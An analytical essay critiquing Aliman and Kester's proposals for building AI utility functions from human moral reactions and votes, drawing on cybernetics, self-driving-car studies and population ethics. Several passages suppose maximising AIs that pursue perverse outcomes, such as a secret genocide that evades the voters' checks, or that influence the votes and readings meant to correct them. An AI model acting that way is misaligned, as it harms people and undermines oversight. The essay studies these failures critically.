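Aliman and Kester use a second result from cybernetics, the good regulator theorem, to argue that an ethical function must be a model of people's moral intuitions. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system, a regulator that responds to it, and the outcomes the two produce together. They measure the regulator's success by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become less predictable.

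Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely and a keeper controls the gate of the village reservoir. The water stays at a normal level if he opens the gate in wet years and closes it in dry years. If he does the opposite, a wet year brings a flood and a dry year brings a shortage. A keeper who always responds correctly gets a normal level every year, so the entropy of the water level is zero. A keeper who responds correctly in dry years but tosses a coin in wet ones gets, on average, a normal level in three years out of four and a flood in one, so the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

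The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could always lower the entropy by producing one of those outcomes more often. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model because it maps the system's states to responses, such as "wet, so open; dry, so close".

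This is a very weak sense of "model", since the keeper doesn't need to understand rain or even know how large the reservoir is. The measure of success is also strange for ethical purposes. Suppose the keeper blows up the dam whatever the weather. The reservoir is then always empty, so the entropy is zero, and he regulates the reservoir as successfully as the careful keeper. He also counts as a model, because he has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby begin their paper with a set of good outcomes, which could exclude an empty reservoir, but they prove the theorem using entropy.

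Critics have mostly attacked the gap between the title and the proof. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model is broad enough to cover systems that don't use one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

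Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the same complaint about the title and prove a replacement. They note that the 1970 theorem excludes regulators that are equally successful but more complicated than necessary, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged. In the new theorem, a good regulator is one that can keep itself and its environment within a "good set" of states from a suitable starting point. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system.

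The new theorem is more general, but it doesn't help Aliman and Kester either. The good set comes from outside, for example from a robot's designer, and the theorem doesn't determine what belongs in it. In an AI that runs the village's water supply, the utility function plays a similar role. It defines success, while the AI regulates the water supply. If the theorem applies at all, it requires the AI, not the utility function, to have a model of the water supply.

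Aliman and Kester might instead treat the utility function as the regulator, whose task is to keep its own scores in line with people's intuitions. It would then have to give each intuition a fixed score, but that follows from the definition of the task and doesn't require a theorem. Such a model also needn't represent anyone's mental state. It could be a language model that predicts people's verdicts from written descriptions of plans.

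The cybernetic results support giving the function any input that changes the judgements it has to match. The case for making that input a mental state depends on psychological evidence, which is suggestive but does not establish how much B, P and E add.

### Which change excludes which example

It helps to test the two changes separately on the six examples that Aliman and Kester discuss. The table also includes a function with neither change. This function adds up everyone's PERMA score in the outcome, with a cap on each element so that pleasure can't make up for a lack of everything else.

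| Goal and perverse result | Neither change: total PERMA score | Transition only | Evaluator only, judging the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us smile: paralysed faces | Excluded | Excluded if the function requires consent | Excluded |
| Make us happy: electrodes | Excluded | Excluded if the function requires consent | Excluded, unless she is a committed hedonist |
| Make all people happy: everyone killed | Excluded | Excluded if everyone alive at the start counts | Excluded by most people |
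| Make all people happy: forced lobotomies | Excluded | Excluded if the function requires consent | Excluded |
| Make all people flourish: everyone killed | Excluded | Excluded if everyone alive at the start counts | Excluded by most people |
| Make all people flourish: secret genocide | Excluded | Excluded if killing lowers the score | Not excluded |

Consent appears in the transition column because the outcome may not show whether people gave it. Someone who has had a lobotomy might not object afterwards, but the transition would show that the AI forced it on her. Every entry in that column depends on a rule that somebody has to write.

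The evaluator's main advantage is that she doesn't need a separate rule for each case. But she can reject the secret genocide only if she learns about the killings, so only this example also requires the other change. If the function includes both changes, an ordinary evaluator who hears each plan in full will presumably reject all six.

The function with neither change also excludes all six, because killing people lowers the total. Aliman and Kester's two new examples therefore don't show that every outcome-only function fails. To complete their case against U(s′), they need the other fault of totals, which is that they tend to favour enormous populations.

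### Judging with a mind and valuing minds

A utility function that depends on mental states can be mistaken for hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in themselves. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, Peter de Blanc examines an argument that makes this mistake. According to this argument, all your decisions depend on the state of your mind, so you can only choose between experiences that you expect to have. On this view, if you would die to save other people, it must be because you expect a moment of enormous satisfaction first.

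De Blanc replies that this confuses the mind doing the judging with the future mind it imagines. You use your present mind to compare possible futures, but you can compare them by any feature, including how many people have ice cream. One commenter on the essay imagines that your best friend is dying. If he takes Pill A, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you take Pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he recovered and will have pleasant hallucinations of talking to him. Most people would presumably choose Pill A, although Pill B would make them feel better.

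In Aliman and Kester's formula, m is the evaluator's mental state while she is judging. Ruth can be horrified by a genocide that never causes her or the survivors any pain. Even if v measures how unpleasant her horror is, that measurement is evidence of what she thinks of the plan. The formula is therefore compatible with hedonism but doesn't require it.

Aliman and Kester don't always distinguish the two. They say that augmented utilitarianism, in its most basic form, could rely on "predicted utility", meaning people's beliefs about how they would experience a future from a first-person perspective. By that standard, Pill B is better, because the years after it would feel much better than the years after Pill A. To get the answer most people would give, the function has to use how you feel now about the whole transition, including your friend's death.

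Uₓ also resembles agent-relative consequentialism, since both attach rankings to particular people. On this theory, everybody should bring about the best outcome, but which outcome is best can differ between agents. A mother should perhaps save her own child instead of two strangers' children, because her child's survival counts for more in her ranking, while the strangers should save theirs.

The difference is that x is the evaluator, while the agent is usually the AI. If Ruth rates a rescue plan highly because it saves her son, her score describes what she wants the AI to do but implies nothing about what either of them ought to do. Aliman and Kester add in a footnote that agent-relative consequentialism is a normative theory with no scientific basis, and that it seems to assume we already understand what "better relative to someone" means. Their formula avoids the second problem by getting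 its numbers from v, but only once someone has specified how v works.

### The 2022 version

In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester describe the inputs differently, starting from what they call the moral chunking problem. Just as an infant learning to talk has to divide a stream of sound into words, a designer has to divide events into pieces that a machine's moral model can refer to. They want the smallest set of pieces that can express most of the ethical frameworks a society might choose, because unnecessary parameters use computing power. They tentatively propose four: perceiver, agent, action and patient.

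The perceiver is the evaluator. The other three come from familiar moral theories. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) on the action, and utilitarianism on the consequences for the patient. Aliman and Kester cite care ethics, Christian ethics and some schools of Indian philosophy for the perceiver's point of view. An AI will often be the agent and a human the patient, but either can take either role when they work together.

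Listing the agent separately is an improvement, because (s, a, s′) doesn't explicitly include who acts. Aliman and Kester cite a 2019 study in which people judged a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car than if a person was driving, whatever the cause. A function based only on the positions of the cars, the collision and the injuries would give both crashes the same utility.

The 2022 version is also less strict. In 2019, Aliman and Kester described dependence on the evaluator's mental state as a requirement for avoiding perverse instantiation. In 2022, they wrote that designers must be able to specify parameters for all four elements, but users need not fill them all in. They also accepted sets of rules as an alternative to a utility function. A user who only wants to forbid killing can therefore specify the action and leave the perceiver blank.

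## From individual reactions to one objective for a society

Ruth can score a new well, a water truck and an eviction plan in one afternoon. An AI that runs a whole country's water supply might compare thousands of plans in less time, and under the mental-state-dependent formula every evaluator would have to react to each of them. Aliman and Kester accept that collecting scores for all possible future scenarios is "obviously not feasible". They propose an approximation in which people vote on what should count instead of scoring plans.

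### Voting on what counts

Aliman and Kester write the approximation like this:

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ × fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a cluster of measurable parameters that tend to vary together, such as road injuries and ambulance call-outs. A parameter that varies independently gets its own cluster. The letter n labels the people taking part and is not an exponent. For each cluster she cares about, person n picks a preference function, f, that turns the measurements into a score. Every extra unit counts the same under a linear function, the first few units count most under a concave one, as they might for hospital beds, and later units count more under a convex one. She also gives each cluster a weight, w, and her weights must add up to 1. The inner sum is her total for a plan, and the outer sum adds up everybody's totals.

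A society produces this function in four steps:

1. It agrees on a measure for checking whether the function works, such as how satisfied people are with their AI systems over the years.
2. It agrees on a list of parameters.
3. Each member chooses her own clusters, preference functions and weights.
4. The society combines the results.

People therefore have to agree on the measure, the list and the method of combining, but they can disagree as much as they like about what matters most. Aliman and Kester compare this to an election in which each person spreads her vote over the parameters. As a shortcut, they also allow a panel of experts, for example from the legislature, to try to write the function the public would have produced.

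Even agreeing on the list is hard, because people have to think of everything that belongs on it. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) drew up a list for self-driving cars from the principles of medical ethics, then asked 100 people to judge how relevant each item was in various traffic scenarios. The participants came up with two items that the researchers had missed, environmental harm and energy efficiency, so a car that maximised the original list would have had no reason to avoid polluting.

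### Adding up three people

Suppose the village is getting a self-driving bus, and the list contains only safety and convenience, each measured from 0 to 1. Route P scores 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for convenience. Route Q scores 0.5 and 0.9. Ruth, Tom and their colleague Anna all use the measurements unchanged, so they differ only in the weights they give to safety and convenience.

| | Weight on safety | Weight on convenience | Route P | Route Q |
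|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Anna | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Total | | | 1.86 | 2.06 |

Route Q wins with an average weight on safety of about 0.53, but P would win if that average rose above 0.6. In a society close to this threshold, the bus could change its route because a few people changed their minds. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) found similar sensitivity in a scenario where an automated car has to decide how to overtake, and small shifts in the weights given to different people's reasons were enough to change the car's choice.

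Now suppose Ruth multiplies her safety function by ten. Her weights still add up to 1, so she has kept to the rules, but P now wins by 8.34 to 5.66. Any factor above about 1.6 would have changed the result. With a factor of ten, P wins whether or not Tom and Anna take part.

Ruth may be cheating, or safety may really matter that much more to her than to the others. We can't always tell which from her choices. If she multiplies her whole function by ten, convenience included, she'll make the same choices as before, even between gambles. Yet P still scores higher, 8.88 to 7.28. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gives each person a scale for comparing her own outcomes, but no way to tell whether one unit on Ruth's scale is as large as one on Tom's. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility and have argued about it since the 1930s.

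Aliman and Kester don't set a common scale for the preference functions. The obvious fix is to require every function to run from 0 to 1, which makes Q the winner again. But this gives someone who feels strongly about buses the same influence as someone who barely cares. That's a reasonable principle for an election, but it means the total measures how much support a plan has, not how much good it would do.

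### A fixed formula again

The new formula no longer includes the evaluator's mental state. It has no term for Ruth's bodily signals, her past or the dread she feels when she hears about the eviction. These may have affected her when she chose her weights, but from then on the AI uses only the weights.

The list can include emotions, and Aliman and Kester want it to include "affective" information. If it includes the distress of evicted families, though, that distress is an outcome for them, like their income, so an outcome-only function could include it too. Of the two changes that Aliman and Kester made to U(s′), the approximation can keep the first, because the list can include features of the action, such as whether it is legal. It keeps the second only in that different people have different weights.

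Between votes, then, the AI maximises a fixed formula, and perverse instantiation can return. Suppose everyone votes for health, friendship and meaningful work, measured as averages over the population. The secret genocide scores very well. It would have horrified every voter, but the list has no entry for killings. The society could add one only if somebody foresaw the danger. An evaluator's reactions might have covered unforeseen plans, but people who vote only on parameters never react to plans.

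A real ethical goal function shows how this can happen on a small scale. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) gave 89 people, mostly students, written descriptions of dilemmas facing a self-driving car. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or had the car do nothing. The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, the legality of the car's action, the victim's age and the victim's responsibility for the situation. The researchers used these choices to calculate a weight for each level of each attribute, so that the options people were more likely to pick have higher total weights.

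Under the resulting function, if one option involves at most a minor injury and the other involves a severe injury or a death, the car takes the milder one. If both involve a severe injury or a death, the car compares totals, in which a severe injury contributes 0.45 and a death −0.70. Obeying the law contributes 0, and a serious violation, such as running a red light, contributes −1.87.

Suppose the car can either obey the law and kill a pedestrian, or run a red light and leave her severely injured, with everything else equal. The lawful death scores −0.70 and the unlawful injury scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42, so a car that maximised this function would kill her. I doubt many of the students would accept this if asked directly, although each weight came from their own choices.

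Some of the weights may also be noise. In the severe cases, low environmental damage scores 0.49, while minimal damage scores 0. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a maximiser would still act on it, choosing low damage over minimal damage whenever two options were otherwise equal.

Gros and colleagues present their function as a proof of concept, and nobody has proposed using it in a car as it is. It predicted 63.8% of the participants' choices, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing between the two actions. It gives everyone the same weights instead of adding up personal functions, so it tests whether researchers can turn moral choices into a formula, but not whether Aliman and Kester's method of combining personal functions works.

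### Revising the formula

Aliman and Kester never expected the first version to be right, and they call their cycle of regular checks and updates a socio-technological feedback loop. *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems*, which they wrote with Yampolskiy and others, adds a division of labour between those responsible for the AI's problem-solving ability and those responsible for its values.

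In the 2022 version, Aliman and Kester describe how this might work for AI deployed across a society. The organisation using the AI encodes its moral parameters within limits set by law. The manufacturer tests the system before release and throughout its life. The AI reports what would have happened if it had acted differently, and auditors and courts can examine these reports. Aliman and Kester argue that any moral model must be "updatable-by-design", because people may always turn out to be wrong about morality. They also point out that people facing a hard decision often invent a new option, which no formula written beforehand could have included.

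Regular revision would probably correct the red-light weight, since a few newspaper stories would be enough to prompt the change. It works less well for harm that is irreversible or hidden. A revision can't bring back the victims of a secret genocide, and if the agreed measure is how satisfied people are with their AI, the survivors, unaware of the killing, will still report that they are satisfied.

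The speed of the AI matters too, because an annual vote may be frequent enough for a slow machine, but a fast one could do most of its damage in the first week. Aliman and Kester quote an example from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about an automated factory with instructions to produce as many bottles as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt from the cost of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

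To shorten the delay, Aliman and Kester suggest that an AI could track the people it works with in real time by monitoring their arousal and asking how pleasant they feel. This would take mental states into account again, but not the ones the original formula required. Ruth's horror at hearing about a plan in advance can stop it, but her raised heartbeat during the eviction comes too late for the first few families. An AI that depends on such readings, or on the next vote, may also have a reason to influence them.

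### Trying out a future in advance

Aliman and Kester also want to test a function before anyone uses it. They propose that people experience a future event as a film or an immersive audio story, and later in virtual reality, while researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant they feel from moment to moment. The formula for the result is:

U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Here Iₙ(t) is person n's instant utility at time t. The integral adds up this utility from the start of the simulation to the end, so someone who feels a steady 2 for 10 minutes contributes 20. The subscript AS stands for "artificially simulated". If the function recommends a plan whose simulation has a very low total, something has gone wrong, and society can fix the problem before deployment.

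The length of the simulation affects the total. If viewers rate a 10-minute film of one plan at 2 per minute and a 30-minute film of another at 1 per minute, the less enjoyable plan scores 30 and the more enjoyable one scores 20. The effect is worse for unpleasant films. Two minutes of a massacre at −8 gives −16, while an hour of a dull planning meeting at −1 gives −60, so the massacre scores higher. Making every film the same length fixes this but ignores how long the real events last. A toothache and twenty years of chronic pain shouldn't both get ten minutes at equal weight, and somebody has to decide how to correct for that.

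A film can also be unpleasant to watch even if the plan it shows is good. Viewers might find it harrowing to watch firefighters carry burned children out of a building but would still want the firefighters to do it.

The integral comes from Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, whose 1997 article *Back to Bentham?* distinguished the utility people experience from the utility economists infer from their choices. Under certain assumptions, including that when a moment occurs doesn't affect its weight, the total utility of an experience is its instant utility added up over time.

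People's memories don't work like this. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer. The second trial contained all the pain of the first and more, but 22 of the 32 volunteers chose to repeat it. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. This is a good reason to measure people's feelings during a simulation rather than ask about them afterwards. It is also a slight problem for Aliman and Kester's framework, which is supposed to capture what people want, because most of these volunteers wanted the option with the worse integral.

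Aliman and Kester argue for simulation mainly because people are poor at predicting their own feelings, a problem the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have studied under the name "affective forecasting". Wilson and Gilbert found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study, young academics expected that being refused a permanent post would make them much less happy for years, but academics who had actually been refused one were about as happy as those who had got it. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the error comes from how researchers ask the question, since people asked how they will feel in general may instead say how they will feel about the event. Wilson and Gilbert disagreed, and the size of the effect is still in dispute.

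If Wilson and Gilbert are right, virtual reality may not help. They attribute the error partly to people focusing on the event and forgetting the rest of their lives, and partly to people underestimating how well they will adapt. A ten-minute simulation of losing your job includes only the event and leaves no time to adapt, so it may reproduce the error in a more vivid form. Asking people who lost their jobs two years ago would be cheaper and probably more accurate, but this works only for events that have already happened to somebody.

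The medium used to present a dilemma also changes people's moral judgements. Gros and colleagues note that immersive formats often make people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person to save several. In experiments with text, images and 3D video, reported in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), the immersive formats encouraged people to reason about outcomes. This result is odd for a theory that began as an objection to functions that score only outcomes.

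Arguably, the immersive answers are better because they are closer to real behaviour, and there is some evidence that they are. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues showed students two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse, and told them that the five would soon get a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the other cage. (No mouse actually received a shock.) Of the students facing real cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Virtual reality and real life thus seem to shift people's choices in the same direction, at least in dilemmas like these.

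But what people do when they have only a few seconds to act may differ from what they would want a machine to do after they had reflected calmly. Someone who presses the button and later regrets it has shown how she behaves under pressure, but she may still prefer an AI that leaves the single mouse alone. Neither the text nor the headset measures her values neutrally, so whoever picks the format has some influence over what the AI will be told to maximise.

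### Whose votes count

The Moral Machine experiment, which ran on a public website, is the largest attempt so far to ask people about the ethics of self-driving cars. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that it collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and regions. Most visitors preferred to save humans, to save more lives and to save the young. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so a single utility function for the whole world would override some people's preferences.

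These answers also depend on whose car it is. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* likewise predicts that owners will be more self-serving about their own cars than about cars in general. Aliman and Kester's voters would have the same conflict, so a society could get two different functions from the same people depending on whether it asked about their own cars or cars in general.

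Visitors to the Moral Machine also tended to spare executives before homeless people, and dogs before criminals. A car guided by a function that accurately added up these preferences would hit a homeless person rather than an executive if it could not avoid both.

Prejudiced voters don't need to be extreme, either. Suppose 100 villagers have to choose a site for a noisy pumping station, and 30 of them belong to an unpopular minority who live in one quarter. Everybody gives a site on the edge of the village 0.5, for a total of 50. For a site in the minority's quarter, the other 70 villagers each give 0.6 and the 30 each give 0.3, for a total of 42 + 9 = 51. The site in the minority's quarter wins, even though each member of the minority rates it 0.2 below the edge site and each of the others rates it only 0.1 above.

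Aliman and Kester's framework offers two defences. The law can forbid the AI to discriminate, and the minority can refuse to accept a parameter that refers to them. Both can fail, because the majority can give a high weight to a seemingly neutral factor with the same effect, such as the station's distance from the market square. The framework for overtaking cars protects people more directly, with a balance function that discourages the car from ignoring any one person's reasons. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method that some scholars favour, in which experts help decide how much ordinary people's intuitions should count. Experts might well reject the preference for executives, but the result would then no longer simply describe what the society wants.

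It also matters who votes. Gros and colleagues say that the evaluators should represent society and that a moral authority, typically a governing body or legislature, should appoint them. Their function treats harm to a child or a working-age adult as worse than harm to someone over 80. Most people may agree, but no participant in their later choice experiment was over 54, and 80% were between 18 and 24.

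People over 80 could join the next study, but animals and people who aren't born yet cannot. Their interests affect the function only if voters give them weight. Voters may do so, since many people care about their grandchildren and about cruelty to pigs, but nobody checks whether the weight is fair, and voters have to give up some of what they want for themselves. The classification that Gros and colleagues used puts harm to animals under environmental harm, alongside property damage. Regular revision eventually gives later generations a vote, but only once they are living with the results of earlier votes.

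Aliman and Kester hope that moral disagreement will shrink over time. They imagine a stable society where everyone has a high level of well-being. Its members would have similar memories, surroundings and bodily feelings, so their moral judgements should become more alike. This is one reason they make well-being the overall goal, in the hope that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. This seems optimistic, since plenty of healthy, prosperous people with loving families disagree about abortion and eating meat. And if agreement makes the function easier to satisfy, an AI might have an incentive to make people more alike than they would have chosen to be.

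### Learning from comparisons instead

Most developers of AI systems show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the answers. The AI then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In an early demonstration from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. Aliman and Kester mention this work as related to their own proposal, since their evaluators would also assign utility to short films. But they prefer to build the utility function from existing scientific knowledge of moral judgement instead of having a machine learn it.

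The two methods have become more alike since then. Gros and colleagues also fitted a model to choices between pairs of options, using similar statistics, so their ethical goal function is in effect a very small reward model with six inputs. Neither it nor a large neural network is safe to maximise without limit. The small model's great advantage is that anyone can read it and find the red-light problem with a pencil, whereas a reader can't make sense of the weights inside a large network. On the other hand, a network trained on many human judgements may give a cruel plan a low score even though nobody listed cruelty as an input. It thus keeps some of what Aliman and Kester wanted from the evaluator and lost when they replaced her with parameters.

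Comparisons also avoid Ruth's trick. When asked to choose between the bus routes, she can only say that she prefers P, while Tom and Anna say Q, and multiplying her function by ten doesn't give her another vote. But her answer looks much the same whether P would be slightly safer for her or would save her life. If people's choices are a little random, a stronger preference makes their choices more consistent, but once Ruth picks P every time, caring even more doesn't change her answers.

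This loss can be serious when people want different things. In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied what happens when developers fit a single model to comparisons from people with diverse preferences. They compared the average utility that people get from the resulting AI with the best average that any AI could have given them, and proved that the standard methods can fall far short of it in the worst case. This worst-case result doesn't show that today's assistants serve most people badly. It does show that developers who collect comparisons still have to combine people's preferences, and that they now do so implicitly through their choice of training method.

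Researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to avoid a single answer where they can. An assistant could present the range of reasonable views on a moral question, or adapt to the values of the person using it. This works for a chatbot, since Ruth and Anna can each have their own. It helps much less with the kind of public decisions Aliman and Kester have in mind. The village has only one bus, so its AI must choose between P and Q, however it learns what people want.

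## Population ethics and the impossibility theorems

An AI that plans housing, medicine or energy for the next few centuries will affect how many people exist and how well they live. To compare such plans, it needs a population axiology, which ranks possible populations that may differ in size and welfare from better to worse. Welfare here means how good a whole life is for the person living it. A life at 0 is no better or worse for that person than one with nothing good or bad in it, and a life above 0 is worth living.

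Aliman and Kester compare two policies. One leads to population A, with about 10 billion people and very high welfare. The other leads to population Z, with about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. Suppose that everyone in A is at 80 and everyone in Z is at 0.1:

A: 10 billion × 80 = 800 billion

Z: 10,000 billion × 0.1 = 1,000 billion

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of welfare, so it prefers Z. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. Its general form is that for any population with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is very low but positive. Improving the lives in A doesn't avoid this, because a large enough Z will still have a higher total. Parfit imagined that people in Z might live on potatoes and Muzak (piped background music).

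Aliman and Kester think the Repugnant Conclusion and perverse instantiation are the same kind of failure, caused by the perspectival fallacy. The cases are similar, since a maximiser told to increase total welfare would aim for Z, and most people who gave it that goal would be appalled. But someone who dislikes the electrodes can look for a better formula, whereas there is a proof that no formula based on welfare alone will give people everything they want from a population axiology.

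### Six conditions that conflict

The simplest alternative to adding up welfare is to say that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. But then adding a million people at welfare level 80 would be only as good as adding a million at level 1, and the first is surely better.

Average utilitarianism ranks A above Z, by 80 to 0.1. But suppose we have to add either 10 billion people at 60 or 1 billion people at −10 to population A. The first group lowers the average to 70 and the second lowers it only to about 71.8, so by this theory it is better to add the people whose lives are worse than nothing. This is an example of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

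Critical-level theories subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding. If the constant is 5, Z gets an enormous negative score, so these theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But 100 people at 4 count for −100 and one person at −50 counts for −55, so the theories imply that it's better to add the person in torment than the hundred with lives worth living.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that every theory of this kind has some such fault. His theorem covers rankings of all possible populations that depend only on people's welfare. No such ranking can meet all six of these conditions:

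| Condition | What it requires | A theory that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better | No reasonable theory |
| Addition | If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still | None that Arrhenius knew of |
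| Minimal non-extreme priority | For some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person slightly below 0 is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare | Maximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off |
| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare | Total utilitarianism |
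| No Sadistic Conclusion | Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare | Average and critical-level theories |
| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare | A theory that Theodore Sider described but did not accept, which gives the happiest people the most weight |

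The theorem also assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, which any ranking by a utility function is.

The proof shows that the conditions lead in a circle. A simpler puzzle works in the same way, though it uses more controversial conditions. It is a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, sets out with populations like these:

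- A has 10 billion people at 80.
- M has 10 billion people at 81 and another 9,990 billion at 0.1.
- C has 10,000 billion people at 0.2.

M seems better than A, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than M, because everyone in C is equally well off and the average is 0.2 instead of about 0.18. But A seems better than C, for the same reason that it seems better than Z. No utility function can represent all three judgements, because it would have to assign M a higher number than A, C a higher number than M, and A a higher number than C.

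People who make all three judgements are like the bullfighting enthusiasts who wanted both bullfights and less suffering. Their goals conflict, so restating them more carefully won't make them compatible.

One response is to give up one of the judgements. Some philosophers, including Campbell, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which is enough to avoid the theorem from 2000. But *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more plausible condition and still derives a contradiction.

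### Eckersley's warning about AI

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that these theorems are a practical problem for machines that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. His examples are autonomous weapons, software that advises courts on a defendant's risk, systems that allocate doctors' time, and AI that takes important actions without its designers' input. He thinks such systems should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense, because any such function would violate some strong moral intuition.

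The danger is greater with a maximiser than with a philosopher. A philosopher who defends total utilitarianism can admit that it has an ugly implication without acting on it, but a maximiser with the same theory will bring about the ugly outcome if it can, because that outcome scores highest.

Eckersley considers several ways out. One is to combine total and average welfare. Suppose a population's score is its average welfare plus a tenth of its total welfare in billions. Then A scores 80 + 80 = 160 and Z scores 0.1 + 100 = 100.1, so A wins. But if Z grows to 100,000 billion people, it scores 0.1 + 1,000 = 1,000.1 and wins. The combined formula therefore still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but only when Z's population is larger.

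Another response to the theorems is to let the AI learn its utility function from human feedback. Eckersley replies that the theorems reflect conflicts in people's own choices, so a machine that learns from those choices and puts every outcome in one order will still have to violate some of those choices. This is also a challenge to Aliman and Kester, who want to build a utility function from human reactions. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to simply choose which condition to give up while people disagree so much about which one it should be.

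### The society that already resembles Z

Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems Eckersley discusses are sound. But they claim that the theorems don't apply to a utility function that depends on the mental states of the people who do the ranking.

Their example is a society, Z₀, that already has about as many people as Z and the same low welfare. People like us are repelled by a policy that leads to Z. But Aliman and Kester suggest that the people of Z₀ might find it repugnant to prefer a policy that leads to A, since getting there might involve people dying out or even a genocide. In that case, which population people find repugnant depends on where they start.

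Aliman and Kester are formally right that the impossibility theorem from 2000 does not apply to their function. The theorem is about a single ranking of populations by welfare, while Uₓ(s, a, s′) scores whole transitions and can differ between evaluators. One society can rank A above Z and another can do the reverse, so there is no single ranking of A and Z for the theorem to rule out.

However, the example doesn't show that the evaluators' mental states matter. If the only way from Z₀ to A is to kill 999 people out of every 1,000, the killing is a good reason to reject the policy, whoever is judging. A function of the transition could penalise the killing without referring to anyone's reaction. The comparison between A and Z is also supposed to hold other things equal, and they aren't equal if one policy involves genocide.

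A fairer test would remove the genocide. Suppose Z₀ shrinks over thousands of years because couples choose to have fewer children. Nobody dies early, each generation is better off than the last, and welfare eventually reaches 800 times its original level. Some people in Z₀ might still mourn the languages and traditions that would disappear. But many would surely be delighted for their descendants, and would then agree with us that A is better than Z.

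### Keeping the evaluator and the action fixed

Suppose an AI can send a ship of frozen embryos to an empty planet. Unpredictable conditions there will determine how many people eventually live on the planet and how good their lives are. Ruth, the village councillor, has to score every possible result.

The starting state and the action are the same each time, and Aliman and Kester's simplifying assumption keeps Ruth the same too. Only the resulting population changes. Because Ruth's scores are numbers, they put the planet's possible populations in a complete and transitive order.

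Ruth may care about things other than welfare, such as whether the colonists are free or have any music. Arrhenius anticipated this reply and compares only populations that are equal in those other respects. If Ruth's scores for these populations depend only on welfare, and cover every possible population size and welfare level, the theorem applies and she must violate at least one of the six conditions.

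Which condition Ruth violates depends on how she reacts. Her colleague Tom, the convinced utilitarian, will accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Ruth probably can't imagine 10,000 billion people, so she may picture one typical colonist and score the planet by how good that person's life seems. That would make her an average utilitarian in practice, and her scores could lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. If she instead thinks mainly about the most miserable colonist, she will violate the priority condition, as maximin does.

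Trying out each planet in virtual reality could make this worse, because a first-person experience shows one life at a time. Visiting a planet of 10 billion people could feel the same as visiting one of 10,000 billion.

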